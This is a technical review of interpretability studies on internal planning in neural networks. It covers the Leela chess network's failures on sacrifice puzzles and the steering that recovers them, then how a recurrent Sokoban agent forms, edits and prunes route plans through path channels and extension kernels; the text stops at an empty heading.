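In the general set, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, meaning the solver at some point has less material than at the start, compared with 26% of the solved puzzles. The figure is 87.3% in the larger collection, but its filters already favour sacrifices, so the general set is the fairer comparison. Most of the correct first moves in the larger collection are checks or captures, and many are both. Leela replaces the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3% of cases. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate.

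### Whether look-ahead still runs

Leela might fail the forgotten puzzles because its look-ahead breaks down. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles. The original rule for altered boards required the correct move's probability to fall below 10%, but in forgotten puzzles it often starts near or below that level. The researchers instead required the correct move's log odds to fall by at least 1.

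The patching results follow the same pattern as before, with somewhat smaller effects. The target square of the 3rd move matters most in the middle and late layers, and its importance fades after layer 11. In 85.9% of the 5,597 usable forgotten puzzles, patching that square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares, which was the criterion for counting look-ahead as present.

They then set L12H12's weight between the target squares of the 3rd and 1st moves to zero. In more than 10% of the forgotten puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, about as often as in the original study. In the mate in two, it cut the probability of the queen capture at the output from 5.8% to 1.0%. The information about the mate still raises the capture's score at the output, but not enough to make it the first choice.

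A probe for the 3rd move's target square reached 79% on forgotten puzzles and 90% on solved ones. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so the gap is probably partly because those positions are harder to probe.

A bias toward captures, rather than look-ahead, might still explain why the correct move ranked first at the middle layers. A better test uses the 2,068 forgotten puzzles where look-ahead is present and the correct move still ranks first at layer 13. Removing the L12H12 weight took the correct move out of first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, while removing the head's other 4,095 weights together did so in 9.8%. Removing both the L12H12 weight and the matching weight in L13H3, one of the extra heads that Cruz identified, raised the figure to 44.4%.

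Sandmann and colleagues treat these as lower bounds, because the information can reach the 1st move's square by other routes. That is reasonable, but in more than half of these puzzles the solution at layer 13 survives the loss of the two best-understood links. The look-ahead probably uses other heads in some of them, and simple heuristics may have found the right move in others, but the study doesn't show how many there are of each.

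In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still leads after the final layer's attention, so the change happens in that layer's MLP. The final MLP's output is also far larger than any other layer's.

### Measuring a preference for safe play

Because quiet moves so often replace sacrifices, the researchers suspected that the late layers have a general bias toward cautious play. They had no direct way to find such a bias in the weights, so they measured it through the moves each layer favours.

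They took their concepts from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of a conventional chess program that scores positions with formulas its programmers wrote by hand. It has separate scores for things like king safety and threats, which the researchers converted so that a higher score is always better for the player to move. If c(s) is the score for one concept in position s, and move m leads to position s′, the move changes the concept by

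Δc(m) = c(s′) − c(s)

A layer's preference for the concept is the average of these changes, weighted by the probability π(m) that the layer gives each move:

Δc(layer) = Σ π(m) · Δc(m)

Suppose a position has only two legal moves, a check that raises the score for threats by 40 and a retreat that lowers it by 10. If a layer gives the check a 70% probability, its preference for threats is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 10 = 25. If a later layer gives the check only 30%, the preference falls to 5.

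The researchers computed this for 10,000 positions from games between computer programs. Early and middle layers favour moves that threaten the opponent and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11 these preferences weaken, and the network increasingly favours moves that protect its own king and reduce the opponent's threats. The positions come from ordinary play, so this shift is a general feature of the network, not specific to the puzzles it fails.

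### Steering against it

A shift in preference that happens alongside the failures need not cause them. To test for a cause, Sandmann and colleagues changed the preference by steering. For each concept and layer, they calculated which small change in the activations would raise the final output's preference for that concept the fastest. They averaged this direction over the 10,000 positions and all 64 squares to get one list of 768 numbers, and scaled it to length 1. Calling the result v, the steered activations on each square are

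h′ = h + α · n · v

where n is the average length of the activations at that layer and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes against the concept. The same vector goes onto every square in every position, so it can't contain the answer to any particular puzzle.

The team tried steering strengths up to 1.5 in both directions. To avoid overstating the gain, they chose the best strength on a random half of the 10,000 puzzles, measured the solve rate on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits. The best result came from reducing the influence of the opponent's threats on the network at layer 13, just before the final layer, which raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. For three of the four safety concepts, steering helped at every layer and did much better than steering with random vectors.

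With α fixed at −0.5, the network solved 519 puzzles that it had failed and failed 129 that it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the larger collection, which was not used to choose α. The researchers conclude that learned preferences for safe play are a primary cause of the failures.

The high recovery figure does not show that steering only uncovers solutions that were already there, because the same setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that Leela had not solved at any layer. Steering probably makes attacking moves more likely in general, which helps in puzzles, where the winning move is often a sacrifice or a check, but may not help in a normal game. An α of −0.5 is also a large push, since it adds a vector half as long as the typical activation.

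Sandmann and colleagues examined a version of this objection, that the concepts might simply stand in for types of move such as captures and checks. Concepts that track these types more closely do steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety concepts steer much better than this relationship predicts. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, steers only slightly better than predicted.

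Steering at layer 2 gives more direct evidence about the final layer. Pushing the network at layer 2 to attack the opponent's king raised the solve rate to 92.1%, though the network then failed 186 puzzles it had previously solved. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that steering recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the final layer. The early push therefore seems to work mostly by stopping the final layer from lowering the correct move's probability, rather than by helping the network find the move.

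### Training target and external search

Leela's policy is trained to match how often an external search visits each move, not to solve puzzles. If that search also favors the quiet move, the network is doing what it was trained to do. To check this, the researchers ran the search from Leela's training on every puzzle, with the original settings. On forgotten puzzles, the search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of them.

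So training would have pushed Leela toward the sacrifice if these positions had come up, but they most likely never did. The policy read from layer 13 is closer to the search's answer than the final output is in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. The final layer makes Leela much stronger overall, and the forgotten puzzles seem to result from a preference that is usually right.

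External search corrects most of these errors. If the engine may search only one position, it plays the policy's top-ranked move and fails every forgotten puzzle by definition. With 8 positions it finds the correct first move in 53.7% of them, with 128 in 92.0%, and with 2,048 in 99.1%. Search helps because Leela evaluates the position well once the sacrifice is on the board. Its average estimated chance of winning rises from 21.6% before the correct move to 75.6% after it.

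The researchers also ran the search with the policy from layer 13. With a budget of 8 positions, it finds 75.3% of the forgotten solutions, so the final layer makes the engine search longer for moves that the network had already ranked first. On the solved puzzles, it does worse at small budgets but nearly catches up by 8 positions, when it finds 98.6% of the solutions.

### Predicting moves from a known mechanism

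Leela misses a mate in two in this position, even though L12H12 carries the relevant information and ablating that head changes the output. Someone who knew only about L12H12 would predict the wrong move. Patching and ablation measure how much a mechanism changes the probability of an outcome. Predicting which move Leela plays also requires knowing what else affects the scores and how strongly, including the last MLP as well as the heads that trace future moves.

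A wrong move is weak evidence that a network can't compute the right one, at least when a readout of an earlier layer gives the right one a probability of 88%. Leela's failure to find short mates in Cruz's hand-made puzzles is therefore weaker evidence against look-ahead than it first seems, though nobody has applied the lens to those positions.

How far this extends beyond Leela is uncertain. Forgotten puzzles also turn up in other Leela networks of different sizes, but Sandmann and colleagues ran the patching and steering on only one. They measured safety with formulas that people wrote for another program, each of which looks only one move ahead, so the network's own preference may only overlap with what the formulas measure. They also don't describe how the last MLP implements this preference. They cite studies of language models in which a correct answer is readable at middle layers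 and late layers replace it, for instance after a prompt with false examples, but whether this also happens to answers that a language model reaches by planning is an open question.

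## The Sokoban agent's internal plan, read out and altered

Leela learned its policy from the results of an external search, so its look-ahead may come partly from the search it copied. The Sokoban agent learned from rewards alone, with no search to copy. Sokoban also suits this kind of study because a complete solution is a set of routes across a small grid, which researchers can draw and compare with the agent's later moves.

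### Pushes that the player can't take back

Each level in these studies is an 8-by-8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by stepping into it, provided the square beyond is free. Because the player can't pull a box or push two at once, many mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner can't be moved, a box against a wall can only slide along it, and a box at the entrance to a corridor may block the player from reaching the boxes further in. The rewards can encourage such mistakes, because pushing a box onto a nearby target earns a point immediately, even if it makes the level impossible to finish.

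Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every level without its running time growing extremely fast as the levels get larger. The agent trained on 900,000 generated levels and was tested on new ones, so memorizing solutions would not have helped. The DeepMind researchers who designed the agent also made two harder sets of levels. The medium set contains levels that a small trained network failed in ten attempts, and the hard set contains levels that a stronger network failed in ten attempts.

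### Three layers and three ticks

The researchers called their design DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a memory (the cell state) and learned gates that control what the memory keeps and passes on. A ConvLSTM arranges the cell state as a grid, with one list of numbers for each square of the puzzle. It updates each square's numbers using those of the square and its eight neighbours, and applies the same small block of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board.

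The version that most studies examine, DRC(3,3), has three such layers with 32 numbers per square in each. At every time step the network runs through all three layers three times before it moves, and each run is called a tick. If i(t) is the encoded board at step t, and s is the state of all the layers, the computation is

s(t, 0) = s(t−1)

s(t, n) = f(i(t), s(t, n−1)) for n = 1, 2, 3

and the state after the third tick carries over to the next step. Nine layers of computation therefore precede every move, and a route that the network worked out at one step is still available at the next.

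Two shortcuts help information travel. The last layer's output feeds into the first layer on the next tick, and each layer sends every square a summary of the whole board from the previous tick. Without the summary, information could cross only one square per layer. After the third tick, a small MLP takes the whole grid as input and outputs the move probabilities and an estimate of future reward. The network has 1.29 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Leela.

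Two groups have trained their own copies of the Sokoban agent and examined their internals. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their copy for 2 billion steps. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps, and it solves 97.3% of new ordinary levels.

### What extra thinking time does

In *An investigation of model-free planning*, DeepMind researchers judged planning by behaviour instead of by what happens inside the network. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar layouts, learn from fairly little data, and do better with more time to compute.

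After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a large ResNet (a deep network without memory) and 84% for an agent with a built-in model for imagining future positions. When the number of boxes rose from four to seven, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance, compared with 34% in the published results for the agent with the built-in model. With only 10,000 training levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 points worse on new levels than on the ones it had trained on, while a smaller version with one layer and one tick did 33.5 points worse.

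Making the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start gave it extra computing time, which improved its performance by about 5% on medium levels. An LSTM whose memory was a plain list instead of a grid gained nothing from the extra time.

The gain from extra ticks is weaker evidence of planning than it may appear. Information takes several ticks to spread across the grid, so more ticks would help almost any computation that involves distant squares, including a heuristic such as checking which areas the player can reach.

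Taufeeque and colleagues found that, in levels their agent solves only with six thinking steps, the agent without those steps pushes its first box onto a target about four steps too early. Thinking steps also help more in levels with long solutions. But the number of thinking steps a level needs doesn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine to solve it, so the network probably isn't running anything like A*. The solve rate drops slightly beyond 16 thinking steps.

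### A route readable 50 steps ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues then trained probes on the network's activations. Their most useful probe predicts, for each square, the direction in which a box will next move from it, or that no box will. They scored it with F1, which combines how often positive predictions are right with how many of the true cases are found. On hard levels its F1 was 86.4%, and it predicted box moves 50 steps in advance with over 90% accuracy. The typical training level takes about 30 steps to solve, so this often covers the whole solution. These figures exclude the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming.

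To test whether the network uses this information, they changed the activations on one square until the probe read a different direction there, then checked whether the box went that way. For activations h and probe weights p, the edited activations are

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

The intervention raises the probe's score for the chosen direction to α if it is below α, and sets the scores for the other directions to zero.

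In 24,000 cases from hard levels, the box followed the edit 49.3% of the time. The agent often ignored edits that would have trapped a box immediately. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. This second measure is generous, but the first includes many edits that a competent player should refuse. Edits to the agent's own planned path worked much less often, 7.1% of the time on the first measure and 20.7% on the second.

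In most cases, the agent returned to a better route once the researchers stopped editing. They suspect this happens because the other squares still hold the original plan, which contradicts the edited square.

### Pacing in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that their agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to its starting square without touching a box. The agent cannot stand still, so looping is its only way to get more computing time before an irreversible push. In their version of the game, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, so a four-step loop loses 0.4 points, while completing the level earns 10.

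They recorded 13,702 loops in medium levels. Most began in the first five steps, when the plan is least developed and a wrong push can do the most harm. To check whether the plan improves during a loop, they paired each step inside a loop with a step at the same point in another episode where the agent was not looping. Without this control, the comparison would mostly reflect how quickly plans develop at the start of any level.

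The probe's F1 was 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at the matched steps, so the agent tends to loop when its plan is poor. During the loop, F1 rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at the matched steps, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37. The distributions overlap, however, and Taufeeque and colleagues accept that some loops are accidental.

They then tested whether standing still could replace the loops. When they forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. They also let the agent play until it was about to begin a loop, then froze it for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps as it would have after the loop. The walking itself therefore seems to matter little.

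Researchers also retrained the agent with an added option to stand still, which carried a smaller penalty than a move. The smaller they made this penalty, the more often the agent stood still, but the total number of steps spent looping or waiting stayed about the same. The retrained agents solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels.

The retraining mainly shows that most loops are a form of waiting, since an agent that stalled for no benefit would also stall in whichever way lost the least reward. The evidence that waiting helps is the faster growth of the plan and the extra levels the agent solves with thinking steps. Together, these results make it likely that reward training produced the pacing because pacing gives the agent more computation.

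### Two concepts on every square

Bush and colleagues tested each of their three conditions for planning with an experiment. They trained probes to find out whether the agent forms plans, tracked how the plans changed from tick to tick to see whether it evaluates them, and edited the plans to see whether they affect its actions.

They expected the network to store a plan on the grid, because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends mostly on its neighbours. They therefore chose two concepts that apply to individual squares:

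- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto this square again before the level ends, and if so, from which direction it will next arrive.
- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off this square again, and if so, in which direction the next one will go.

Each concept has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The values depend on how the rest of the episode goes, so the researchers could label a position only after the agent had finished the level. The second concept also describes how the agent's moves affect the level, since it covers where the boxes will end up.

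The main probes predict a square's value from the 32 activations at that square in one layer. Each probe has only 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to compute the plan itself. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Because most squares have the value "never", they used macro F1, which weights the F1 scores for all five values equally and so gives a low score to a probe that always predicts "never".

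Averaging the F1 scores for the five values gives the following results for the final layer, alongside those of the baseline probes that read only the board:

| What the probe reads | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Board, 3-by-3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Activations, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Activations, 3-by-3 patch | 0.90 | 0.94 |

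The 3-by-3 baseline is the fairer one because its input includes nearby walls and targets, but it still does far worse than a probe trained on the activations at a single square. Adding the activations at neighbouring squares improves the probes little, which suggests that the network stores each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a timed list of its next actions. They trained probes on the entire grid of a layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 parameters each, 64 times as many as the single-square probes, but they beat the baseline only slightly. The plan seems to be a map of routes that doesn't specify when the agent will follow each one.

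The readings, drawn as arrows on the board, form connected paths from boxes to targets, often for the whole level at an early step. They also contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow or a wrong turn, but the network almost always corrects these at later steps. The box routes have fewer mistakes than the agent's path. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network works out the box routes first and then fits the agent's path to them.

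### How the routes grow

To see whether more computation improves the plan, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 ticks. They read the plan after each tick and compared it with what the agent later did. The probes' scores for both concepts rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers. The agent therefore uses the extra time to bring its plan closer to the route it eventually takes.

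The researchers also drew the plan tick by tick in levels designed to make it easy to follow. Some routes grew forward from a box towards a target, while others grew backward from a target until they met a box or the end of another route. This resembles bidirectional search, which works from both the start and the goal and can save computation by meeting in the middle. Ordinary search programs usually extend one position at a time, but this network updates every square at once, so several routes could grow during the same tick.

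Some routes changed after they had formed. In one level, the plan first sent a box down a corridor, the shortest way to its target. But the box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from reaching the other side to push it further. Over the next ticks, a longer route replaced this one. In other levels, the plan sent two boxes to the same target, then redirected one to a free target. Bush and colleagues see these changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans.

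Another test used levels with a corridor that has a box and a target at its far end and a second target at its entrance. The agent can push a nearby box straight onto the entrance target, but doing so blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The corridors were 2, 6, 10 or 14 squares long. To solve at least half the levels of each length, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps respectively. In the longest corridors, the probes showed a path growing back from the far box during the thinking steps. Once the path reached the entrance, the plan for the nearby box changed, and the agent pushed that box aside.

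The dependence on corridor length fits a process that works backward one stretch at a time. A heuristic that recognizes blocked corridors all at once explains it less well, since it should take no longer for a longer corridor. But the test doesn't show that the network compares alternatives. The same pattern would appear if the network extended one route until it met an obstacle and then switched to another, without scoring either.

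Bush and colleagues describe the evidence for search as qualitative because it rests on their reading of selected examples. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their agent doesn't search in the strict sense of making several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They found no probe that could read a plan's value, and no evidence that the network holds several plans at once. They allow that it may judge plans by a measure they didn't test. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later traced the growth of the routes to particular channels and kernels in the network.

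### Steering the agent onto the longer route

Bush and colleagues found causal evidence that the plan affects the agent's behaviour. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one, and edited the plan to make the agent take the long one. They designed 25 levels of each of two types, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 of each.

In the first type, Agent-Shortcut, the agent can walk to the boxes by either of two routes. In the second, Box-Shortcut, three boxes sit next to their targets and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either of two routes. The edits steer the network by adding a trained probe's 32 weights for a chosen value to the activations on a square.

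For an Agent-Shortcut level, the procedure is as follows:

1. On every square of the short route, the experimenters add the weights for "the agent will never step here". They repeat this at every time step.
2. On the first square of the long route, they add the weights for the direction in which the agent would enter it. They stop once the agent has stepped onto that square.
3. They let the agent play the level and count a success only if it solves the level by the long route.

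The edits in Box-Shortcut levels follow the same method but use the weights for box push direction, and the second edit goes on the square where the box starts. As a control, the experimenters repeated everything with weights from untrained probes, scaled to about the same size as the trained ones. They edited one layer at a time and averaged the results over five probes.

| Layer edited | Agent-Shortcut, trained probes | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, trained probes | Box-Shortcut, random |
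|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The gap between the trained probes and random vectors is clearest at layer 3. Elsewhere, random vectors also succeeded in about 30% of cases, probably because almost any disturbance on the short route can send the agent the other way. Their results varied between the five sets, with a standard deviation of up to 38 points. For box routes at layer 1, the gap is only about 25 points.

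After the edits, the plan read from the final layer usually showed the whole long route, although the experimenters had marked only its first square. This suggests that the network completed the route itself. When the experimenters left out the edits to the short route, the success rate fell, much more for the agent's path than for the boxes. The experimenters infer that the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding squares it has marked as "never", and plans the box routes in a different way.

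Disrupting an agent can be enough to make it take a worse route, so Bush and colleagues tested whether editing its plan could improve its play. They used 200 levels with a corridor that could be blocked. The agent solved none of these without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. In one version of the experiment, the only edit marked the square at the corridor entrance as one the agent would step onto, without specifying what to do with the box it would otherwise push there. The agent then moved this box out of the way and solved many levels it had always failed without thinking steps.

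This result is hard to attribute to general disruption, since random vectors work much less well at the best layers. It also suggests that different parts of the plan constrain each other, because changing the walking route altered the plan for the box. Marking the entrance worked well at layer 2, where directly editing the box's direction did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, editing the box's direction worked much better than marking the entrance. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network resolves conflicts between the walking route and the box's route in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3.

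Steering the agent's own path succeeded in up to 98.8% of cases for Bush and colleagues but in only 7.1% for Taufeeque and colleagues. The two teams measured different things. Bush and colleagues edited many squares in levels where two routes work, so their result shows that the plan can decide between them. Taufeeque and colleagues edited a single square in ordinary hard levels, where most alternatives are bad. They also report that the simpler way of adding probe weights did not produce effects in those levels.

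Bush and colleagues found that very strong edits worked less well, as did strong edits to several squares, and they attribute this to activations leaving their normal range. Edits of moderate strength worked best, which is some evidence that they act through the normal mechanism.

### When the plan appears in training

If the network's use of thinking time depends on its plan, both should appear at about the same point in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million training steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels the agent could solve with five thinking steps but not without them.

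Copies of the agent whose plans were easier to read benefited more from thinking steps, and the benefit became reliable only once the agent's final layer represented both concepts well. The probes had to be retrained for each copy because the concepts depend on the agent's future actions, which change as it learns. In a second comparison, copies whose plans improved more between the first and fifteenth ticks also solved more additional levels with thinking steps.

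The second comparison is more useful because the amount by which the plan improves during thinking time is closely tied to the proposed explanation. Many abilities improve together early in training, so two of them rising at the same time is weak evidence that one depends on the other. Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar timetable in their agent, with most of the benefit of thinking steps appearing within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit later shrank slowly for medium levels, and they speculate that the agent had learned better when to stop and think without being made to.

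### Altered levels and other networks

Bush and colleagues also looked at the plan in levels unlike anything in training. In one set, they removed the agent from the board, so nothing could push the boxes. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels the plan faded after many steps, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The network also formed routes in levels with five or six boxes.

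In another set, they added a wall partway through the level to block a planned route, and the plan switched to a different one. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of the five examples they show. They guess that it stayed the same in the other two because the network treats some routes as finished and stops working on them. A planner that compared all its options again at each step would have found the shorter route.

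These are a few selected examples, so they show what the network can do but not how often. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind. The main network can handle a grid of any size, but the MLP that chooses the move works only at the training size. They replaced the MLP with probes that read the next move from the final layer and combined the readings from all the squares. Without further training, this version solved 64 of 484 levels larger than the training size in both dimensions, including one of 13 by 17 squares. It also solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15, but failed larger ones regardless of how many thinking steps it had.

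The plan doesn't seem to depend on having three layers and three ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues found a weaker version in a network with one layer and one tick. Its plan was less accurate for distant moves but improved with thinking steps, and the agent also paced in circles. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in agents with one layer and nine ticks, and in agents with nine layers and one tick.

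Each team also studied a ResNet, which has no memory between steps and so can't use thinking steps to refine a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan in their ResNet's activations that affects its moves, and Bush and colleagues report evidence that theirs also plans. Recurrence therefore seems unnecessary for representing a plan, though it lets the network keep working on one over several moves.

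Bush and colleagues also probed a DRC agent trained on Mini PacMan, a simplified Pac-Man. The ghosts move partly at random, so a fixed route is less useful than in Sokoban. The researchers report evidence of planning there too, but present the probing results as preliminary. They consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

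## How the Sokoban agent builds, prunes and chooses a plan

Probes show which routes the Sokoban agent has stored, but not how the network computes them. To find out how, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied the weights of the DRC(3,3) agent that their group had already probed, in *Interpreting learned search* (2025), retitled *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* for the 2026 conference version. The weights are the same in every level, so an explanation based on them should apply beyond the levels tested. The researchers call their account partial.

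### Path channels

The network keeps 32 numbers per square in each of its three layers. Anyone who follows one of these numbers across the whole board gets a map with one value per square, which researchers call a channel. The network has 96 of them. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by hand and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | What the channel marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one particular direction |
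| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will step in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's next move, on the agent's own square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The same next move, copied to every square |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

When a box-right channel has a high value at a square, the agent will push a box on that square to the right. A route that goes right and then down appears as a row of active squares in a box-right channel, leading to a column of active squares in a box-down channel. The 59 path channels consist of the box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels.

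The maps are hard to read because many are shifted a square or two from the board they describe, and some mark a future move with a strongly negative value instead of a positive one. The researchers corrected for the shifts by trying each possible offset and keeping the one that best matched the board and the later moves. A regression on features of the current board and future moves predicted the box-movement channels with a correlation of 66.4%, compared with below 20% for the current board alone.

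Each direction has short-term channels, and most have long-term ones. The short-term box channels predict moves over the next ten steps, and the long-term channels predict moves up to 50 steps ahead, both with an area under the ROC curve above 95%. This means that if we randomly pick one square where the move will happen and one where it won't, the channel has a higher value at the first square more than 95% of the time.

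The network needs both long-term and short-term channels because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the agent will push one box right across a square now and another box down from it later. The long-term box-down channel marks the later push well in advance, while the short-term box-right channel blocks the short-term box-down channel on that square. After the agent has pushed the first box, the blocking ends and the signal for the later push passes from the long-term channel into the short-term one.

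### Testing the labels

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing the information they carry over from earlier steps should affect how the agent plays. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues ran the network on the previous board from a blank state and used the resulting activations to overwrite one group of channels. The overwritten channels then held only what the network could compute from that board in a single step.

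Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also overwrote 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times as much as overwriting the 37 other channels. This suggests that most of the long-lived information is in the path channels, though the 10.5% drop shows that the other channels hold some too.

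The researchers then edited the channels to change the agent's next move. They tried this at 10,000 points in the game and compared their results with those of the probes that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
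| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| 2024 probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| 2024 probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The scores near 100% are the least surprising, because the next-action channels feed almost directly into the output. The agent-movement score is lower partly because the agent-movement channels affect the agent only when it isn't pushing a box, and the score includes cases where it is.

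Editing box-movement channels worked only slightly better than steering with the box probe, and the margins of error overlap. For the agent's own path, editing the channels worked more than twice as often as steering with the probe. The probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the future move, so steering with it partly changes channels that have no effect on that move. This probably explains some of the gap, and it means a weak result from steering with a probe can lead researchers to underestimate how much a plan matters.

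### How one tick changes the plan

For every square, each layer computes four lists of 32 numbers, known as the gates i, j, f and o. Each gate adds up contributions from the board, from the layer below and from the layer's own output at the previous tick, then squeezes the sum into a fixed range. The range is −1 to 1 for i and o, and 0 to 1 for j and f. The cell state c and the output h are then

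c = f · c(previous) + i · j

h = o · tanh(c)

where the function tanh also keeps values between −1 and 1. The channels in the table above are channels of h.

To find out which parts of the network matter, the researchers replaced each one with its average. Replacing the cell state that enters each step lowered performance by 21.28%, and replacing f lowered it by 2.66%. When they replaced i, j, o or h, the network solved no levels. The plan therefore passes from tick to tick mostly through h and the kernels that read it, not through the cell state, so the researchers could concentrate on the kernels between path channels.

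### Starting and extending a route

The encoder, the first layers that process the board, has no non-linear steps, so Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply its kernels by the gate weights to get a single 9-by-9 kernel from the picture of the board to a gate. A combined box-right kernel activates squares to the right of a box or the agent. It also activates squares to the left of a target, since a box that reaches the target by moving right must come from there. The network therefore starts short pieces of route at both ends.

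Other kernels then lengthen the pieces. Let R and D be the maps for box right and box down, with columns x counted from the left and rows y from the top. In an idealised form, one tick adds to the box-right map

a·R(x−1, y) + b·R(x+1, y) + t·[D(x, y−1) + D(x+1, y)]

The a term extends a route forward. If the agent will push a box right from one square, its kernel marks the next square, where the box will land, for another push right. The b term works backward from the target, marking the square the box would have to come from. Taufeeque and colleagues call the kernels behind these two terms linear plan extension kernels.

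The t terms come from turn plan extension kernels, which link channels for different directions. If a box arrives from the square above, the network may mark a push right as the next move. It may also mark a push right when the square to the right is already marked with a push down, because the two moves would join up. Turn weights are smaller than linear ones, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it.

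The researchers regard these kernels as part of a transition model, a representation of how an action changes the situation. The kernels do encode the fact that a pushed box moves one square in the direction of the push. However, the network extends a route for each box separately. Unlike an ordinary search program, it has no single representation of the whole position after several pushes.

The pattern is clearest in the average over many kernels. In plots of individual kernels, many showed it, but most did not. The linear and turn kernels therefore describe the weights' combined effect well, but not each connection.

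The kernels supply a cause for the growth from both ends that Bush and colleagues had seen in selected examples.

On their own, the extension kernels would continue a route past a target or into a wall. The researchers traced how the network prevents this in one box-right channel, L1H13. The kernels spread activation onto the box's own square and the target's square, but the encoder and the entity channels for targets cancel it by adding negative values there. Walls have a similar effect.

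The same kind of cancellation removes moves the agent has already made and leaves the rest of the route in place. After a push, the agent and the box appear in new places on the board, and the encoder adds values of the opposite sign to the plan on those squares.

### Pruning a dead end

When a route runs into a wall, the network has to unmark the squares leading there as well as stop extending the route. The extension kernels also do this unmarking, because they pass on negative values as readily as positive ones. A negative value at one end of a route spreads to the squares before or after it and weakens them, until the network drops that stretch of the route.

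Taufeeque and colleagues traced this through a 20-by-20 level built for the purpose. The network started one chain of squares at the box and another at the target. The chain from the target came to a junction (D1) where it could go straight up or turn left. The linear kernel was stronger than the turn kernel, so the chain went up. At D2 it met a wall and turned, and at D3 it met another wall.

The o gate was strongly negative on the wall at D3, and the negative value spread back along the chain toward D2. This weakened the upward route at D1 enough for the left turn to become active. The new chain eventually joined the chain from the box, giving a correct route.

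To test whether the negative values caused this, the researchers made the values on the wall squares near D3 positive. The network then stopped backing out of the dead end and tried to connect the two chains through the wall.

They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan lost more than half its activation in one step after a neighbouring square had gone negative. Making the negative square positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term channels. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as choosing between directions and avoiding pushes that would make a level unsolvable, but they did not remove those cases to check. The test covers only the neighbouring square, so it shows that negative values spread but not how often the network then finds a better route.

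An earlier project at FAR AI, the same research organisation, found a simpler form of this mechanism. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a small network that fills squares with positive or negative values, working inward from the ends of a maze. When all the values reaching a junction are negative, the network fills it with a negative value and continues. The method relies on the maze being a tree, meaning it has no loops, but Sokoban boards often have loops. A tree has only one route between any two points, so the network never has to choose between two good ones.

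### Two equal routes

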